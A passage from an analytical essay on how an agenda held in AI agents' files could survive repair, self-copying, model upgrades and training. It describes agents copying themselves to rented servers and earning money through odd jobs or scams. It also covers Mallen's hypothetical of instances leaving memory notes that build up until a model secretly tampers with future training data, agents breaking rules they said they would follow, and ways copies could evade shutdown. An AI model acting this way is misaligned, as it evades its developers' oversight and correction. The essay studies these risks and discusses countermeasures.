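Finally, somebody has to repair damaged copies. This is simple while one good copy remains, but otherwise a reader can only guess at what is missing. Goyal and Ray had models repair notes that another model had written. The target was 90% of the accuracy that the new model achieved with its own notes. Working only from the damaged notes, the models missed this target for all 48 test histories. With the original history available, they reached it for 34 of the 48 in one of the two directions tested. The test was hard because the answers were random codes that no model could guess. A model could probably work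 out from a damaged plan that the company wanted its documents converted, but not which 300 it had already checked.

Some developers want agents to survive a change of model. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) defines an agent by its identity, memory and code, and treats the model as a replaceable part. An operator who follows this design moves the agent's files to each new model, along with any agenda they contain.

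### Agents that copy their own files

*Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, considers agents that copy themselves. The files that make one OpenClaw agent different from another take up about 50 kilobytes. Even with its history and task lists, an agent's text is unlikely to exceed a millionth of the size of a large model's weights. To copy itself, the agent uploads these files to a rented server, then downloads the free OpenClaw software and runs it there. The new agent pays a company for access to a model over the internet, so the original agent doesn't have to copy any weights.

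In eggsyntax's harmless example, an owner asks an agent to copy itself, and the agent sets up the server with the owner's account while the owner sleeps. The worrying version is a copy that no person controls. eggsyntax acknowledges that RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, had already covered this kind of copying in 2025.

AgentWorm and the texts in *Mind Viruses* had to get someone else's agent to follow them. An agent that starts its own copies avoids that problem, since each copy begins with the files as its own instructions. But it loses the free computation that someone else's agent would provide. Eggsyntax suggests that such agents could use free hosting, do odd jobs, ask for donations or run scams.

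Several commenters doubted that this would pay. One pointed out that the models capable of such work were expensive, and said their own OpenClaw agent was so passive that it kept asking for permission. Another expected agents to produce many cheap copies and let most fail. By this commenter's estimate, the money to buy one copy 500 million tokens (units of text slightly shorter than a word) could instead buy 100 copies five million each. If two of the 100 each earned enough to fund 100 more, the number of successful agents would double each generation.

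Every copy still depends on a host, a payment system and usually a model provider, and any of these could cut it off. In March 2026 eggsyntax thought model providers were especially well placed to do so because freely downloadable models were still poor at long tasks. Those models have improved since, so this protection is probably weaker now. An agent can also switch to another provider, but then a different model reads its files and may not follow the instructions in them.

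Eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 below 20%, not counting scams that people start. One commenter argued that a diverse population of these agents would be very hard to shut down. Eggsyntax was less sure, since many evolutionary lineages die out. The commenter who expected many cheap copies warned that half-measures could leave only the agents best at evading them, as an unfinished course of antibiotics can leave resistant bacteria.

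This route seems better at preserving an agent than an agenda. Software copies files word for word, but an agent that must earn its living has less time to convert documents. If copies that stop converting documents can afford more successors, they will become more common.

### Does the route determine the harm?

*Persona Parasitology* (2026) applies the biology of parasites to the chatbot personas that users spread in 2025 through seeds and spores. It treats the underlying pattern of information as the parasite and the persona as a symptom. On this view, a persona could sincerely want to cooperate with people while the text behind it spreads in ways that harm them, so the persona's good intentions would be poor evidence that the text was safe.

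The predictions come from a trade-off. A parasite gains by taking more from its host, but loses if the host dies before passing it on. Suppose a mild persona leads its user to recruit one person a month for 20 months, while a harsh one leads its user to recruit five a month but drives the user away after two months. The mild persona gets 20 new users and the harsh one gets ten. But if the harsh persona's user leaves behind posts that later bring in another 15 people, its total rises to 25, more than the mild persona's.

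*Persona Parasitology* therefore expects the least harm from personas in long private relationships and more from those that get people to post. It expects the most harmful texts to be ones that can spread through training data, because a text in a training set can affect later models whatever has happened to the person who posted it. If texts pass directly between AI systems, harm to people no longer slows their spread.

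That last step leaves out the readers' training. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents generally passed on harmful beliefs less readily than benign ones, so selection can work against harm even when no person is involved, though only against harm that the model recognises.

The post makes four specific predictions. The table shows what would count against each one and what makes it hard to test.

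| Prediction | Evidence against it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Different strains specialise in different routes | Texts in late 2026 look as uniform as before, or single personas use many routes | There may have been too few generations |
| Traits that help spread persist, while decoration changes | Spirals and symbols last as well as requests for continuity | Models can produce both without copying |
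| Texts adapt to countermeasures within months | Suppression works and no new variants appear | Someone may have rewritten the text on purpose |
| Cases become either mild or severe | Most cases are moderately harmful | Mild cases rarely attract attention |

The first prediction is the easiest to test because it has a deadline and anyone can collect public posts. The fourth is the hardest, and the post expresses uncertainty about it. Researchers can test the second and third in the laboratory, where they know each text's ancestry. In *Mind Viruses*, breeding did not produce a text that could keep spreading among the warned agents. This counts slightly against the third prediction, though a public network would allow far more texts to be tried.

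Commenters on the post reported that the personas were in decline. A forum moderator estimated that such submissions had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier level. Another commenter rechecked recorded cases and found only about half still active. A third attributed the phenomenon to habits GPT-4o had acquired in training, and thought it had largely ended with that model. *Persona Parasitology* allows for this outcome, noting that developers replace models within months, whereas biological parasites have far longer to adapt to their hosts. If the personas did disappear with GPT-4o, their texts stopped working when the model changed, even though the seeds were still online and some users wanted them to work.

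### Values passed on through memory

An agenda could also develop inside a company without anyone planting it. Alex Mallen gives a hypothetical example in *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. One instance of a model dislikes how its developer treats AI systems and leaves a note in long-term memory to make later instances care about this too. Those instances add their own notes, and the concern eventually becomes strong enough for the model to secretly tamper with the training data of future models.

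An instance with a long-term aim has a reason to leave notes that influence its successors, while one that cares only about its current task does not. So even if long-term aims are rare, the instances that have them will write a large share of these notes. If one instance in 1,000 formed such an aim and left a note, a company running 10,000 instances a day would accumulate ten notes a day.

Tests before release could miss such an aim because it might not exist yet. Testers can fill a memory with invented entries, but they can't easily reproduce months of instances choosing what to keep.

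A commenter replied that selection among memories should favour quick results over long-term plans. A memory that proves useful within a day can go through about 180 rounds of selection in six months, while one whose benefit takes six months to appear goes through only one. On this view, sloppy habits and shortcuts should spread through memory before any plan to gain power does. The commenter also doubted that ordinary text could turn current models into schemers. Mallen answered that deployed instances return to the same projects, so it is natural for them to think about protecting their work from later changes.

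The experiments so far fit the commenter's view better, at least for memory in plain text. Harmful beliefs spread poorly on several models even when researchers bred texts to spread them. But those experiments provide little evidence about memory that people can't read, such as stored patterns of a model's internal activity, which Mallen also considers.

Mallen's countermeasures rely on the model behaving well at first. Developers can periodically delete its memory or restore an earlier version. They can divide the memory into several independent stores, so that a note in one doesn't reach every instance. They can also use a copy of the model that lacks the memory to check the work of the copies that have it. The checker can't have picked up an aim from notes it hasn't read, but it may lack the context to recognise a bad action. Asking the instances to report suspicious notes is less reliable,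 because an instance that agrees with a note may not report it. In 2025, Mallen described the whole risk as speculative, with no clear examples.

### Reaching the next model through its training

If enough of an agenda's text ends up in public, a later model could learn it in training without opening any of the original files. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses what happens to public text when models learn from it and then add to it. Riis uses n-gram models, which predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. They are simple enough for Riis to work out the long-run results exactly.

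Some text disappears by chance. If a word makes up a share p of the existing text, and a model generates M new words, the chance that this word is missing from the new text is:

(1 − p)ᴹ

A word that occurs once in a million words has about a 37% chance of never appearing when the model generates a million words, and less than a 0.01% chance when it generates ten million. A missing word is permanently lost if the new text replaces all of the old, but if it replaces only a tenth, the word becomes a tenth rarer and may recover. On average, a word's share stays the same from one generation to the next, but chance can reduce a rare word's share to zero.

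Long, distinctive passages are less likely to survive than single words, because the models lose the context needed to continue such a passage and use more common phrasing instead. An agenda's vocabulary could therefore last in public text after its exact instructions have disappeared.

What people choose to publish also affects what survives. If they publish whatever is typical, the text eventually contains only what a short-context model could have produced, but richer structure can survive if they select for quality, correctness or novelty. An agenda that people found striking enough to repost might benefit from this selection too.

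Riis also shows that a later model trained on this text will reproduce its patterns as closely as the model's design allows. Riis doesn't claim that modern language models behave like n-gram models, so the analysis helps explain the mechanism but doesn't predict what modern models will do. Even a rare text might have an effect. *Persona Parasitology* mentions research on data poisoning (attackers planting text in training data) in which the amount of text needed did not grow with the size of the training set.

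However, a model can learn a text without obeying it. A model trained on thousands of chain letters can write a convincing one without trying to send copies. Developers also filter their training data and then train the model further to behave as they want. The more plausible danger is that training on the agenda makes a model more likely to comply when it reads the agenda again in a file. Deleting the files wouldn't undo that training, so the developer would have to retrain the model.

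### Twenty copies and one reader

A rough calculation shows why readers matter more than copies. Give the conversion plan 20 copies, and let a weekly clean-up delete each one with a probability of one half, independently of the others. As long as one copy survives, agents restore the rest before the next clean-up. The chance of losing all 20 at once is:

(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

With one clean-up a week, that would happen about once in 20,000 years. But without repair, the last copy would disappear within six weeks on average.

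Now let all the agents run the same model, which the company replaces every six months, and let each new model refuse the plan with a probability of 0.3. The average time until a model refuses is:

6 months / 0.3 = 20 months

The plan has only a 49% chance of getting past the first two upgrades (0.7 × 0.7). Doubling the copies from 20 to 40 would make almost no difference, because the same model reads every copy, and if it refuses, they all fail.

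Several unrelated models would help the plan much more. If each of three models independently had a 0.3 probability of refusing at each upgrade, all three would refuse at the same upgrade only 2.7% of the time. If agents on any willing model could pass the plan back to the others, it would last about 18 years on average. But developers often learn from the same research, so their models are unlikely to refuse independently. If one upgrade in ten made all three refuse at once, with each model's overall rate still at 0.3, the average would drop to about four and a half years.

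The refusal rate of 0.3 is invented, and it might not stay constant, because developers who learn about such texts can train later models against them. But if a model refuses the conversion plan and leaves it in the files, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with an unsafe instruction, the next model may take it up again. To end the agenda for good, the company would have to remove the copies while its current model is refusing.

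### What would be left after several upgrades?

Even a model that accepts the plan may act on it differently. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) loaded the same files onto GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three models from different developers. The files described an assistant that never breaks rules and included memories of three occasions when it had resisted pressure to break them. Over 5,760 runs, the researchers asked each agent how it would handle such pressure, gave it a decision to make in a regulated field, and then pushed back on its answer.

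Every model said it would follow the rules, but some broke them more often than others under pressure. Switching models changed behaviour significantly in some cases but not in others. The files made one model much more compliant and had a negligible effect on the other two. So the text of an agenda can survive unchanged and still lose most of its influence on what the agent does.

The format of the text also matters. Goyal and Ray had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, read each other's memories. When the memories were records with fixed fields, accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point from what the reader achieved with its own records. With free-form notes, accuracy rose by 9.91 points when one model read the other's notes and fell by 13.28 points when they swapped roles, probably because one model left more out of its notes. A table of documents and their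 status should therefore transfer well. But a fixed format holds only what its designer provided for, so the upkeep clause will be lost unless there is a field for standing instructions.

The exact wording of the conversion plan is likely to last longest if operators move the files from one model to the next. It will change much sooner if each model summarises the plan for its successor. In the long chains in *Mind Viruses*, such retelling preserved the request to spread the text better than the belief that came with it.

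A change of model could reverse that order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to self-replication even when the payload was harmless. A model like these might reject the upkeep clause but carry on converting documents, since the company still wants that done. The original aim would then survive without the clause because people supported it. An aim that the company didn't share would depend on each new model accepting the clause.

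To find out whether a new model is still pursuing the plan, the company would have to check what happens to the documents. Asking the model wouldn't be enough, because all three models in Kang and colleagues' experiment said they would follow the same rules and then behaved differently.
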